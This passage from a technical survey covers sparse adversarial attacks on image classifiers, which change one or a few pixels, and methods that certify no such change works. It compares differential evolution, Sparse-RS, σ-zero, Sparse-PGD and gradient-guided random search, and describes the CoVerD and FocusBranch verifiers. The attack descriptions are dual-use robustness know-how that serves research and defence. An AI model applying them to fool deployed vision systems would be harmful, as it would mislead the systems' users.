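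If the random search had only 100 tries, it did remarkably well, making the all convolutional network misclassify almost half of the images. The comparison would also be very unfair, since a successful evolutionary search took at least 12,400 evaluations on average. If the random search had 80,000 tries, harmful changes could be extremely rare on most of the images where it fooled the network, and the comparison would be much closer to fair.

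Even 80,000 random tries per image would not make the comparison equal, because the success rates for differential evolution come from nine targeted searches per image. Most of these searches failed, and a failed search runs for all 100 generations, or about 40,000 evaluations. The nine searches therefore use roughly 300,000 evaluations per image, about four times as many as 80,000 tries and 3,000 times as many as 100 tries.

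The number of tries the random search made affects how much of differential evolution's advantage can be attributed to guidance rather than extra tries. If the random search made 80,000 tries per image on VGG16 and broke 15.57% of the images, four times as many tries could have raised that to about 50% at most, well below the 63.53% that differential evolution achieved. Guidance must then have helped, provided both methods faced comparable images. For the other two networks, extra tries alone could explain the whole gap. If the random search made only 100 tries per image, extra tries could explain the gap on all three networks.

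It is also uncertain whether the images were comparable. None of the six success rates corresponds to a whole number of images out of 500, so the samples may not have contained the stated 500 images.

The course of the searches gives some direct evidence that they were guided. Su and colleagues plotted the fitness over the generations for 30 successfully attacked Kaggle images per network. For some images, the probability of the true class fell smoothly, as it would if each generation built on the last. For others, it dropped abruptly between two generations, which looks more like luck.

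The per-try rates in the table depend on the assumption that every image has the same error rate, which the results of the same experiment contradict. Differential evolution starts with 400 random candidates. If every image had an error rate of 0.69% per try, those candidates would include a harmful one for 94% of images, yet the full search broke only 68.71%. Many images must therefore have a much lower rate, possibly zero, and others must have a higher one.

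When images differ in this way, the calculated rate underestimates the average. For example, suppose half of the images have a rate of 10% and the other half have no harmful changes. A hundred tries then break almost exactly 50% of the images, but the average rate per try is 5%, about seven times the calculated 0.69%. If the random search did make 100 tries, its result therefore implies an average rate of at least 0.69%. Such a rate seems plausible, since a random white pixel lowered the accuracy of Cavey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by a little over 1 percentage point.

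Optimisation succeeded four times as often as random guessing on VGG16, but only 1.4 times as often on the all convolutional network. Su and colleagues conclude that harmful pixels are common in the all convolutional network and Network in Network, but not in VGG16.

The choice of images mattered at least as much as the search method. On the all convolutional network, guessing succeeded on 49.70% of the Kaggle images, while differential evolution succeeded on 22.60% of the original ones. Guessing also had the higher success rate on Network in Network, at 41.72% against 35.20%. Su and colleagues report no random search on the original images, so these results do not show how often guessing succeeds on clean, correctly classified pictures.

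### Other optimisers and full searches

Later researchers have tried to make the search faster or more successful. Roith and colleagues compared several black-box methods on the same task, with a limit of 10,000 evaluations for the convolutional networks InceptionV3 and VGG-16 and 40,000 for AlexNet. The table gives the share of ImageNet images on which one pixel changed the label:

| Method | InceptionV3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
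|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Single candidate with random jumps | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Natural evolution strategy | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |

Consensus-based optimisation, which moves a group of candidates towards a weighted average of their positions and adds random movement, gives almost the same results as differential evolution. A natural evolution strategy tests small variations around one candidate to estimate the best direction. This works poorly here, probably because a small shift in position either selects the same pixel or jumps to a neighbour that may have a quite different effect. Roith and colleagues describe the landscape of the one-pixel problem as only weakly structured, which limits how much one try can help any optimiser choose the next.

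On AlexNet, half of the successful attacks by differential evolution took 785 evaluations or fewer, under 2% of the limit. The single-candidate method succeeded on fewer images, but half of its successes on AlexNet took at most 18 evaluations. Those images were probably so close to being misclassified that almost any search would have succeeded.

Su and colleagues' average of 25,600 evaluations for AlexNet is much higher, partly because of their stopping rule. Their search continued until the probability of the true class fell below 5%, even if the label had already changed. Their figure therefore overstates the number of evaluations needed for a first error.

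*Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, Agrawal and Manocha, 2022) replaced differential evolution with an elaborated version of simulated annealing. Basic simulated annealing keeps one current solution and repeatedly tests a variation of it. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a change that worsens the score by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. The search can therefore leave a poor region early on, but later it accepts almost only improvements.

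Despite the title, the experiment allowed 25 altered pixels. On 100 ImageNet images, with at most 15,000 evaluations each, differential evolution lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 83% to 72%. Simulated annealing lowered it to 13%. Zhou and colleagues also tried better starting points, which they took from another attack that identifies influential regions of the image. The gain was small: accuracy fell to 11% with these starting points and 13% with random ones. (Their main comparison gives 13% for the full method, so the two sets of results do not quite agree.)

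The large difference between the optimisers is weak evidence about one-pixel attacks. With 25 pixels, differential evolution caused errors on only 13% of the correctly classified images, about the same as Roith and colleagues achieved with a single pixel on other networks. Changing 25 pixels should cause far more errors than changing one, so the version of differential evolution that Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline was probably poorly tuned.

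Another way to save evaluations is to learn a search strategy in advance. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* presents OPPSLA, a tool that uses training images to complete a partly written attack program. It fills the gaps with conditions on the image's pixels and the classifier's outputs. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the finished program often needs only a tenth as many evaluations as earlier attacks, with an equal or higher success rate. The program also works on other classifiers, whereas differential evolution starts a new search for each image.

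*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists other variants, including RISOPA, which adds gradient information to an evolutionary search and is reportedly 57 times faster than differential evolution. The success rates in the review come from different networks and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The review's range for differential evolution, 42% to 71% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, also omits the lower rates that Su and colleagues found on the original CIFAR-10 images and in their final ImageNet experiment.

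Unlike these searches, a full search misses nothing, but the time it takes grows quickly with the number of colours. At the speed of the MNIST search in *AESOP*, testing all 17 billion one-pixel changes to a single CIFAR-10 image would take more than two weeks.

Roith and colleagues point out that allowing only a few values for each colour channel would take less computation. With two extreme values each for red, green and blue, a pixel has eight possible colours. An ImageNet picture of 224×224 pixels then has about 401,000 possible changes, ten times the limit that Su and colleagues set for one search. But a CIFAR-10 image has only 8,192, fewer than the 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations that their successful searches took on average. Trying every change once would also cover all nine wrong classes, replacing nine separate searches.

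Trying every pixel in eight extreme colours would miss pixels that cause an error only in an intermediate colour. These may be uncommon, since the MNIST results suggest that most errors begin once a pixel is brighter or darker than some threshold. On small images, this search is therefore a useful check on any optimiser, and it also counts the pixels that are harmful in at least one of the eight colours.

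## Attacks that choose several pixels, and what guides the choice

A one-pixel search gains little from a change that lowers the margin without changing the label, because the next pixel it tries must replace that one. A search with a larger budget can keep the change and add others, but it has far more sets of pixels to choose from. A CIFAR-10 image contains about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels, even before the choice of colours. An attack that changes several pixels therefore needs a good way to decide which ones to try next.

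### Early methods

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) ranked pixels using derivatives, which measure how fast the output for each class rises as a pixel gets brighter. They looked for pixels that, when brightened, would raise the output for a chosen wrong class and lower the total for all the others. A pixel's score is the rate of the rise times the rate of the fall, or zero if either change is in the wrong direction.

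Very few single pixels both raised the chosen class and lowered the others, so the attack scores pairs instead. Suppose one pixel raises the chosen class at a rate of 5 but also raises the others at 0.1, while a second lowers the chosen class at 0.5 and the others at 6. Neither meets both conditions alone, but together they raise the chosen class at 4.5 and lower the others at 5.9. The attack turns the best pair white, recomputes the rates and repeats. On MNIST it reached the chosen wrong class in 97.10% of attempts, altering 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. Later papers call the method JSMA, for Jacobian-based saliency map attack. The method scales badly because the number of pairs grows quickly with image size, reaching about 1.3 billion for a 224×224 image.

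LocSearchAdv, the refined search of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, needs no derivatives. It starts with a random tenth of the pixels, recolours each one in turn and records the probability of the true class. It then changes the few pixels that lowered this probability most, keeping their colours within the valid range. In the next round it tests only pixels in small squares around those. On ImageNet it altered about 0.5% of each image's pixels, or around 200. More than 23% of the pixels it chose were among the 10% with the largest derivatives, compared with 10% expected by chance, so testing pixels one at a time recovered part of the information in the gradient.

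*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) uses the geometry of the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one, which it treats as flat near the image. The program finds a nearby point on the boundary by changing all pixels slightly, then computes which way the boundary faces there. From this it identifies the colour value that moves the image furthest towards the boundary per unit of change. It changes that value as far as needed, or as far as the valid range allows, and moves on to the next value if the image has not reached the flat approximation. Because real boundaries curve, it repeats the procedure until the label changes.

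SparseFool changed the label of every ImageNet image tested, on four networks, by altering about 0.21% of the pixels, or roughly 105 in a 224×224 image. On CIFAR-10 it needed 11 to 13 pixels for a typical image. Differential evolution needed about two but took at least 240 times as long.

Modas and colleagues also tested random changes on ImageNet. In each colour channel, they set as many randomly chosen values to 0 or 255 as SparseFool had typically changed. This altered the label of only 9.6% to 18.2% of the images, depending on the network. The rate may be slightly lower for correctly classified images, because they counted any change of label, whether or not the original label was right.

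Keeping colours within the valid range can make an attack much less successful. An earlier method that ignored this limit fooled the network VGG-16 on almost 100% of ImageNet images by changing 0.037% of the pixels. When Modas and colleagues clipped its colours back into the valid range, the rate fell to 13%.

In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) went back to random choices but kept only the ones that helped. The attack starts with k random pixels in random extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of them for new random pixels and keeps the new set only if the loss (a measure of how well the network still recognises the true class) falls. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on. Sparse-RS uses only the network's outputs, yet it outperformed every white-box attack that Croce and colleagues compared it with on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

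### σ-zero, Sparse-PGD and sparse-AutoAttack

Following a gradient is awkward with a pixel budget because the number of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation. A colour value that changes by δ adds

δ² / (δ² + σ), with σ = 0.001,

to the total. A change of 0.5 adds 0.996, almost a full unit, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. The attack uses gradient steps to lower the margin and this total together.

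The smooth total leaves many tiny changes in place, so after each step the attack cancels every change below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, then rises while the image is misclassified, which removes more changes, and falls otherwise. On an ordinary ResNet-18, the median ImageNet image needed changes to five individual red, green or blue values, which could lie in as few as two pixels. Images that the network already mislabels count as needing no changes, so including them would lower the median.

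*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) separates the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. The attack stores a colour change and a score for every pixel, but applies the change only at the k pixels with the highest scores. Each gradient step adjusts both the colours and the scores. A small adjustment to the scores often leaves the same k pixels selected, so the search can get stuck. If the selection stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores.

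Sparse-PGD has two versions. The projected version updates colours only at the k selected pixels, which refines the current selection. The unprojected version updates colours everywhere, so a pixel that enters the selection later may already have a useful colour. Neither version is stronger on every network.

Sparse-PGD can also fail badly where the gradient is misleading (gradient masking). Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS often does better in these cases, provided it has thousands of tries. They combined the methods in sparse-AutoAttack, which runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, the projected version and Sparse-RS in turn, for 10,000 iterations each. Once one attack causes an error on an image, the later ones skip that image.

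With a limit of 20 changed pixels, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS each reduced a standard ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.9% to 0.0%. SparseFool reduced it to 17.5% with the same limit. SparseFool's 100% success rate came from tests in which it could change as many pixels as it needed. On 500 test images from a 100-class version of ImageNet, sparse-AutoAttack with a limit of 200 pixels reduced a standard ResNet-34's accuracy from 83.0% to 0.0%. Tests with limits this high cannot show which of the strong attacks is better on a standard network.

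The published rankings differ. Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero beat Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and an older attack in 17 of 18 comparisons. But in the most recent comparison, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026), σ-zero with 5 pixels left a standard CIFAR-10 network with 26.7% robust accuracy, while sparse-AutoAttack left it with 5.7%.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether an attack counts pixels or colour values. If the budget counts pixels, an attack that changes a pixel's red value can also change its green and blue values without using more of the budget. σ-zero minimises the number of changed colour values, so each of those extra changes would add to its total. It also searches for the smallest change that works, whereas the other attacks use the whole budget.

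### A proposal and an acceptance rule

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats all these attacks as the same kind of loop. Each step proposes a new set of pixels and colours, and an acceptance rule determines whether it replaces the current set. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to choose its proposals and accepts every one, even if the margin rises. Sparse-RS proposes sets at random and accepts only improvements.

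A simple model shows how much the acceptance rule can matter. An image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of them helpful, and the attack can change at most 20. Each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount when set to its best colour. The label changes once the altered set includes at least 10 helpful pixels.

Suppose first that a program draws a fresh set of 20 pixels each time. The researchers bound its chance of success per draw by

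C(20, 10) × (50/1024)¹⁰ = 184,756 × 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to pick 10 of the 20 pixels. That is at most one success in about 7 × 10⁷ draws. The exact chance in this model is lower still, about one in 250 million.

Now suppose that the program swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps a swap only if the margin falls. If the set already contains j helpful pixels, a swap helps when it removes one of the 20 − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the 50 − j helpful pixels still outside. The chance of this is

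(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1004.

Starting from none, the first helpful pixel takes about 20 tries on average and the tenth about 45. The total is about 300.

Those 300 tries use no gradient, but they do need the margin or a similar score, because labels alone do not register partial progress.

If the programs could change only one pixel, and one helpful pixel were enough, both would succeed about once in 20 tries, because there would be no partial progress to keep. This may partly explain why differential evolution's one-pixel success rate was only 1.4 to 4 times that of random guessing.

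The model uses illustrative numbers and leaves out the search for colours. If each helpful pixel worked in only one of the eight extreme colours, the step-by-step search would need roughly 2,400 tries, and blind drawing would need at least 7 × 10¹⁶.

The model also assumes that the effects of different pixels add up. A test on real networks compared the effect of swapping one pixel for another with the sum of the separate effects of removing the first and adding the second. The correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00. This supports the assumption for single swaps, but does not test whether the effects of ten pixels add up.

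### How well a gradient predicts the effect of a new colour

To predict the effect of a new colour, an attack multiplies the gradient at the pixel's current colour by the size of the change and adds up the results for red, green and blue. The prediction would be exact if the slope stayed the same all the way to the new colour. For other cases, the study proves the bound

|Δm − gᵢ · v| ≤ λᵢ C / 2.

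Here Δm is the true change in the margin, gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i, v is the change in that pixel's colour values, and C is the number of colour channels (3 for a colour image). The quantity λᵢ limits how fast the gradient can change as that pixel's colour changes.

The proof follows the pixel along a straight line from the old colour to the new one. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most λᵢ t|v|. Adding up the resulting errors along the line gives at most λᵢ|v|²/2. Each colour value lies between 0 and 1, so it can change by at most 1, and |v|² is at most C.

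Suppose the gradient predicts that a new colour will lower the margin by 0.4. If λᵢ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.3, so the margin must fall by at least 0.1. If λᵢ is 0.5, the error can reach 0.75, so the margin could rise by up to 0.35.

The effect of a change is easier to predict when an attack alters every pixel slightly. If no value may change by more than 8/255, the predicted effect of each pixel is up to about 32 times smaller than for a full change, but the largest possible error in that prediction is about 1,000 times smaller.

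The researchers did not estimate λᵢ. The proof also does not cover points where the slope jumps, which most networks have, for example where a layer replaces negative numbers with zero. The bound explains why a gradient can mislead a few-pixel attack, but measurements are needed to find out how often this happens.

### Position, colour and removal

The researchers ran a search on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks, and paused it just before steps 100 and 1,000. At each pause, for images on which the search had not yet succeeded, they computed the true effect of changing each possible additional pixel to the colour selected using the gradient, and of restoring each altered pixel to its original colour. They then compared these effects with the effects predicted from the gradient.

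The table gives the results just before step 1,000. The first two columns of figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the gradient ordered the pixels perfectly and 0 means its order was no better than random. The last column shows how often the gradient picked the best of the eight extreme colours, which random choice would do 12.5% of the time. "Adversarially trained" networks learned from images that an attack had altered, in this case by faint changes to all pixels.

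| Networks | Which pixel to add | Which pixel to remove | Best colour found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, nine adversarially trained | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26% to 36% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |
| ImageNet, four adversarially trained | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15% to 23% |

On the standard networks, the gradient was useless or slightly misleading for choosing which pixel to add, but better than chance for choosing the colour. On ImageNet, it was much better for identifying which altered pixels contributed least and could be dropped.

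The pixels predicted to lower the margin most could be the worst choices. On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but adding one of them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

These measurements describe difficult images, since the attacks had already succeeded on the easier ones. The gradient was more useful earlier in the search. Just before step 100, gradient-guided swaps on the standard CIFAR-10 network were accepted 1.8 times as often as Sparse-RS's blind swaps, but this advantage had disappeared by step 1,000.

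The removal scores also help explain why the more successful attack differs between networks. The rank correlation for removal was at least 0.36 on the five CIFAR-10 networks where Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS, and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS won.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

The researchers used these findings to design Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It begins with k random pixels in random colours and then repeats these steps:

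1. Draw some pixels to add, with a mild preference for those that the gradient ranks highly.
2. Draw the same number of altered pixels to remove, with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least.
3. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient favours, and restore the removed ones.
4. Run the new image through the network, and keep the new set only if the margin has fallen.
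5. If it has not fallen, go back to the previous set and do not propose the same pixels again until a later swap succeeds (or too few untried pixels remain).

The number of pixels swapped starts at 80% of the budget and shrinks to one or two. The search stops as soon as the classifier's label is wrong.

The strength of each preference depends on a temperature T. A pixel's chance of selection is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is its score in standard deviations above the average. GRS uses T = 4 for adding, which makes a pixel two standard deviations above the average about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as an average one. It uses T = 1 for removing, which makes such a pixel about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen.

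A strong preference weakens the attack when adding pixels. On three adversarially trained ImageNet networks, a few pixels have such extreme scores that even with T = 2 the search chooses among only one to three of the 50,126 available pixels. In a preliminary test on two of these networks, adding pixels with T = 1 left robust accuracies of 13.0% and 11.0%, while T = 4 left 7.4% and 7.8%.

To see which parts of GRS matter, the researchers removed them one at a time. The acceptance rule had by far the largest effect. When GRS accepted every proposal, robust accuracy rose from 6.0% to 17.5% on the standard CIFAR-10 network with 5 pixels, and from 3.3% to 27.3% on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with 50 pixels. Allowing repeated proposals made almost no difference on either network, though it weakened the attack on some adversarially trained networks.

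The researchers tested the other parts on an earlier version of GRS, which left 5.8% on the standard CIFAR-10 network. Choosing positions without the gradient raised this to 6.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Random colours raised it to 6.7%, and removing the gradient altogether raised it to 7.1%. On this network, checking each proposal lowered the figure by more than 11 percentage points, while using the gradient lowered it by only about one.

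The gradient seems to help more on ImageNet. With 50 pixels, robust accuracy on the standard ResNet-50 was 5.3% under Sparse-RS and 3.3% under GRS, and the gap was much wider on one adversarially trained network. But part of the gain may come from extra computation, because both attacks were allowed 10,000 steps and each GRS step takes about three times as much computation as a Sparse-RS step.

### Where standard networks stand

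Attacks with the same budget can yield very different robust accuracies for the same network. The table of robust accuracies includes two attacks not yet described. PGD₀ takes gradient steps and, after each one, cuts the result back to k changed pixels. GreedyPixel ranks the pixels once, using the gradient at the original image, and sets them one by one in that order.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 ResNet, 5 pixels | ImageNet ResNet-50, 50 pixels |
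|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 61.1% | 42.2% |
| PGD₀ | 23.5% | 48.2% |
| σ-zero | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 8.7% | 3.7% |
| Sparse-RS | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| GRS | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 5.7% | 2.6% |

The CIFAR-10 network withstands five changed pixels on at most 6% of images, but someone who tested it only with GreedyPixel would conclude that it does so on most.

GRS and sparse-AutoAttack are about equally strong on these two networks. Across 18 test settings, most of them with adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, GRS was significantly stronger in eight and at most one percentage point weaker in nine others. GRS also uses less computation, with 3 units per image compared with up to 7 for sparse-AutoAttack.

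On the standard CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy is about 21% with 3 pixels, 6% with 5, below 1% with 8 and 0.1% with 10. Ten pixels are about 1% of the image. With five randomly placed white pixels, the CIFAR-10 network of Cavey and colleagues was still about 81% accurate. The networks differ, but that probably explains at most a small part of the gap of 75 percentage points.

On ImageNet, the standard ResNet-50 keeps about 17% robust accuracy when the attacker can change 20 pixels, 3% with 50 and less than 1% with 100. Fifty pixels make up about the same share of an ImageNet image as one pixel does of a CIFAR-10 image, so larger images do not protect a network in proportion to their size. Changing 50 pixels gives the attacker many more combinations to choose from than changing one.

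Robust accuracy measured with any single attack is too high, because GRS and sparse-AutoAttack fail on partly different images. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds lowers robust accuracy to 5.0% on CIFAR-10 with 5 pixels. On ImageNet, it falls to 15.0% with 20 pixels and 2.0% with 50. Further attacks would probably break a few more images.

### Adversarially trained networks on ImageNet

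The study also tested four ImageNet networks that their developers had trained to resist faint changes to all pixels. Three are convolutional, and the fourth, XCiT-S12, is a transformer. The table gives robust accuracy under GRS on 1,000 images.

| Network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-18, trained by Salman and colleagues | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
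| ResNet-50, trained by Salman and colleagues | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained by Wong and colleagues | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| XCiT-S12, trained by Debenedetti and colleagues | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50s were hardly better than the standard one at 20 pixels, and only a few percentage points better at 50. Their resistance to faint changes gave them little protection against large changes to a few pixels. The transformer did much better, with 26.4% at 50 pixels compared with 4.0% to 7.7% for the three convolutional networks.

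The comparison does not isolate the effect of the transformer design, because XCiT-S12 differs from the other networks in both design and training. Debenedetti and colleagues trained it with a recipe they developed specifically for robust transformers. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, which may differ between the networks. A fair test would train a transformer and a convolutional network of similar size in the same way, and would include a transformer with standard training.

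The two adversarially trained ResNet-50s come from different groups, yet their results at 50 pixels differ by only one percentage point. This is some evidence that differences in training do not explain the whole gap, but two training methods are too few to show how much a better one could achieve.

The attacks may also fall further short of the best possible attack on the transformer than on the convolutional networks. At 50 pixels, robust accuracy on XCiT-S12 was 40.3% under Sparse-RS, 28.4% under sparse-AutoAttack and 26.4% under GRS. It was 23.4% when counting images on which either GRS or sparse-AutoAttack succeeded as failures. On the convolutional networks, combining the attacks lowered robust accuracy by less than two percentage points. A stronger attack could therefore narrow the gap in robust accuracy between the transformer and the convolutional networks, but it would have to succeed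 on most of the remaining images to close it.

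## Proofs that no few-pixel change succeeds

A failed attack leaves open whether a harmful change exists, whereas a certificate proves that none does. The simplest way to obtain a certificate is to try every possible change, as *AESOP* did for single pixels in MNIST images. This becomes impractical when more pixels can change. A 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, about 80 million triples and 15.6 billion sets of four. At *AESOP*'s speed, trying every combination of grey values would take about 17 to 21 days per image for pairs and more than 3,000 years for triples.

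The programs described below address an even harder problem, because they allow each altered pixel to take any value between black and white. Each set of pixels can then be changed in infinitely many ways, so the programs compute bounds on the margin instead of testing individual changes.

### Bounds for a fixed set of pixels

Suppose 34 particular pixels of a digit may take any value and the other 750 stay as they are. A bound-propagation program works through the network layer by layer. For each neuron (a single number in a layer's output), it computes a range certain to contain its value. If the final range for the margin lies entirely above zero, no recolouring of those 34 pixels changes the label.

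The computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones. Much of the excess comes from the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, which the program encloses between two straight lines. If the input to this step lies between −1 and 3, the upper line rises from 0 to 3 over that range. At an input of 0, the line allows an output of 0.75, although the true output is 0. This excess accumulates over the layers, so the program may fail to prove that a label is safe even when it is.

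Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is an exact method that gives each neuron a yes-or-no variable for whether its input is negative, then searches all consistent combinations. It is much slower than computing bounds, so the programs use it only for the few cases that the bounds can't resolve.

### Calzone and CoVerD

If no recolouring of a given set of 34 pixels changes the label, no recolouring of any four of them does. One successful check therefore covers all 46,376 sets of four inside the 34. To certify an image against all four-pixel changes, a program must check a collection of larger sets, called a covering design, in which every four pixels of the image lie together in at least one set.

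A small example has seven points and the triples 123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345 and 367. Each of the 21 pairs of points lies in one of the triples, so checking the seven triples covers all 21 pairs.

Calzone, a program from 2023, applied this idea to few-pixel changes. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, describe how it works:

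1. Sample pixel sets of many sizes, to estimate how often the bounds succeed at each size and how long a check takes.
2. Choose the sizes that should minimise the total time, and fetch a suitable covering design.
3. Check each set with GPUPoly, a bound-propagation program that runs on graphics processors.
4. If a check fails, split that set into smaller sets that still cover all the necessary combinations, and check those.
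5. If a set is already as small as the budget and its check still fails, run MILP, which either proves the set safe or finds a harmful change.

Given enough time, Calzone always either proves that no change succeeds or finds one that does. But it often exceeded its five-hour limit when five pixels could change. One reason was that its covering designs were far larger than the smallest possible. On average, they had four times as many sets as the best-known lower bound when four pixels could change, and 8.4 times as many when five could.

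CoVerD, the successor by Shapira and colleagues, starts with designs from projective geometry that use very few sets. The seven triples above are the simplest of these. Such designs exist only for certain numbers of points, and 784 isn't one of them, so CoVerD takes a design with too many points and deletes the surplus ones from every set. The resulting sets differ in size but still cover everything, and there are no more of them than before.

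One run on an MNIST digit shows the trade-off between using fewer sets and using smaller ones. The network was fully connected, and the budget was four pixels. CoVerD could choose 137,561 sets averaging 41 pixels or 292,561 sets averaging 34. The bounds succeeded for 66% of the sampled 41-pixel sets and 94% of the sampled 34-pixel sets, so CoVerD chose the smaller sets. Including the splits, it made 659,326 checks in 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors and never needed MILP. At about 16 milliseconds per check, checking all 15.6 billion four-pixel sets separately would have taken about a year on the same machine.

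On images without a harmful change, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four altered pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. It also certified some images against six altered pixels within 42 minutes. Calzone had not been tested with six.

### The convex-hull method

When CoVerD checks a set of 34 pixels against an attacker who can change only four, its bounds allow all 34 to change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, reduced this excess by building the pixel budget into the bounds.

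Bound propagation repeatedly has to find the lowest value of a weighted sum of the pixels. Take a weighted sum with weights wᵢ, where pixel i has the value xᵢ and may move anywhere between aᵢ and bᵢ. The most that this pixel can lower the sum is its lowest contribution,

dᵢ = min(wᵢ(aᵢ − xᵢ), wᵢ(bᵢ − xᵢ)).

The lowest possible sum is the original sum plus every dᵢ if all pixels may change, or plus only the k most negative dᵢ if at most k may change.

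Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give an example with three inputs between −1 and 1, of which at most two may change. The inputs are −0.3, 0 and 0.65, the weights are 2, −3 and 7, and the original weighted sum is 3.95. Changing each input can lower the sum by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55, respectively. Subtracting all three reductions gives a lower bound of −12, while subtracting only the two largest gives −10.6. In their small example network, this tighter bound and similar improvements raise the lower bound on the output from −1 to 0.05, which is enough to prove that the output stays positive.

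The method is named after the convex hull of the allowed images, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The allowed images do not form a convex shape themselves, because the midpoint between two of them may not be allowed. For example, if two images each have a different pixel altered, their midpoint has both pixels altered, which exceeds a budget of one. If an unchanged pixel counts as 0, a pixel moved all the way to a limit counts as 1, and a pixel moved part of the way counts as a fraction, then the hull contains every image with valid colours whose total is at most k. With a budget of two, it includes images in which four pixels have each moved halfway to a limit.

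A weighted sum always reaches its lowest value over the hull at one of the corners, which are images the attacker could produce. The new bound is therefore exact for weighted sums, and the remaining slack comes from the straight lines around the zero step.

Allowing invalid colours adds almost nothing to the volume of this shape when there are many pixels, but it makes the bound much worse, lowering it to −19.15 in the example. The added volume lies in thin spikes where a single pixel moves twice as far as its limit, and the weighted sum is lowest in those spikes.

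Even the exact version is too loose to certify most whole images in one step. With one altered pixel, it certified 36 of 95 robust images on a small convolutional MNIST network, and none on a larger one or on the CIFAR-10 network. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen therefore used it inside CoVerD, where it succeeds on larger pixel sets, which reduces the number of checks. The combination was 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast as CoVerD alone on the hardest tests.

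The table covers the first ten test images for each network, except those the network misclassified. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The neuron counts come from *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), which later used the same networks.

| Network | Neurons | Pixel budget | Images certified | Harmful change found | Minutes per certificate |
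|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 to 74 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 1 to 148 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 3,604 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 to 201 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, adversarially trained | 4,504 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 to 64 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 34,688 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 11 to 218 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 3,604 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 to 37 |
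| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, adversarially trained | 4,504 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 to 41 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 4,852 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 25 to 158 |

Only one of the 72 images remained undecided after five hours on eight graphics processors. When the program found a harmful change, it usually did so within ten minutes, because it can stop at the first one.

### FocusBranch

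FocusBranch, a program built by Deng and colleagues, sums the largest contributions in the same way but divides the problem differently. Suppose an image has four pixels, A to D, and two may change. The lower bound on the margin is 0.8 for the original image, and the pixels can lower it by at most 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. The two largest reductions add to 0.9, so the bound falls to −0.1 and the check fails.

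FocusBranch can now consider separately the cases where a particular pixel is altered. If C is altered, the total reduction is largest with A, at 0.7, and the margin stays positive. If D is altered, the total reduction is at most 0.6. These two checks cover five of the six pairs, leaving only A with B to check. On an MNIST digit with a budget of five pixels, one successful check that assumes two particular pixels are altered covers about 79 million sets of five.

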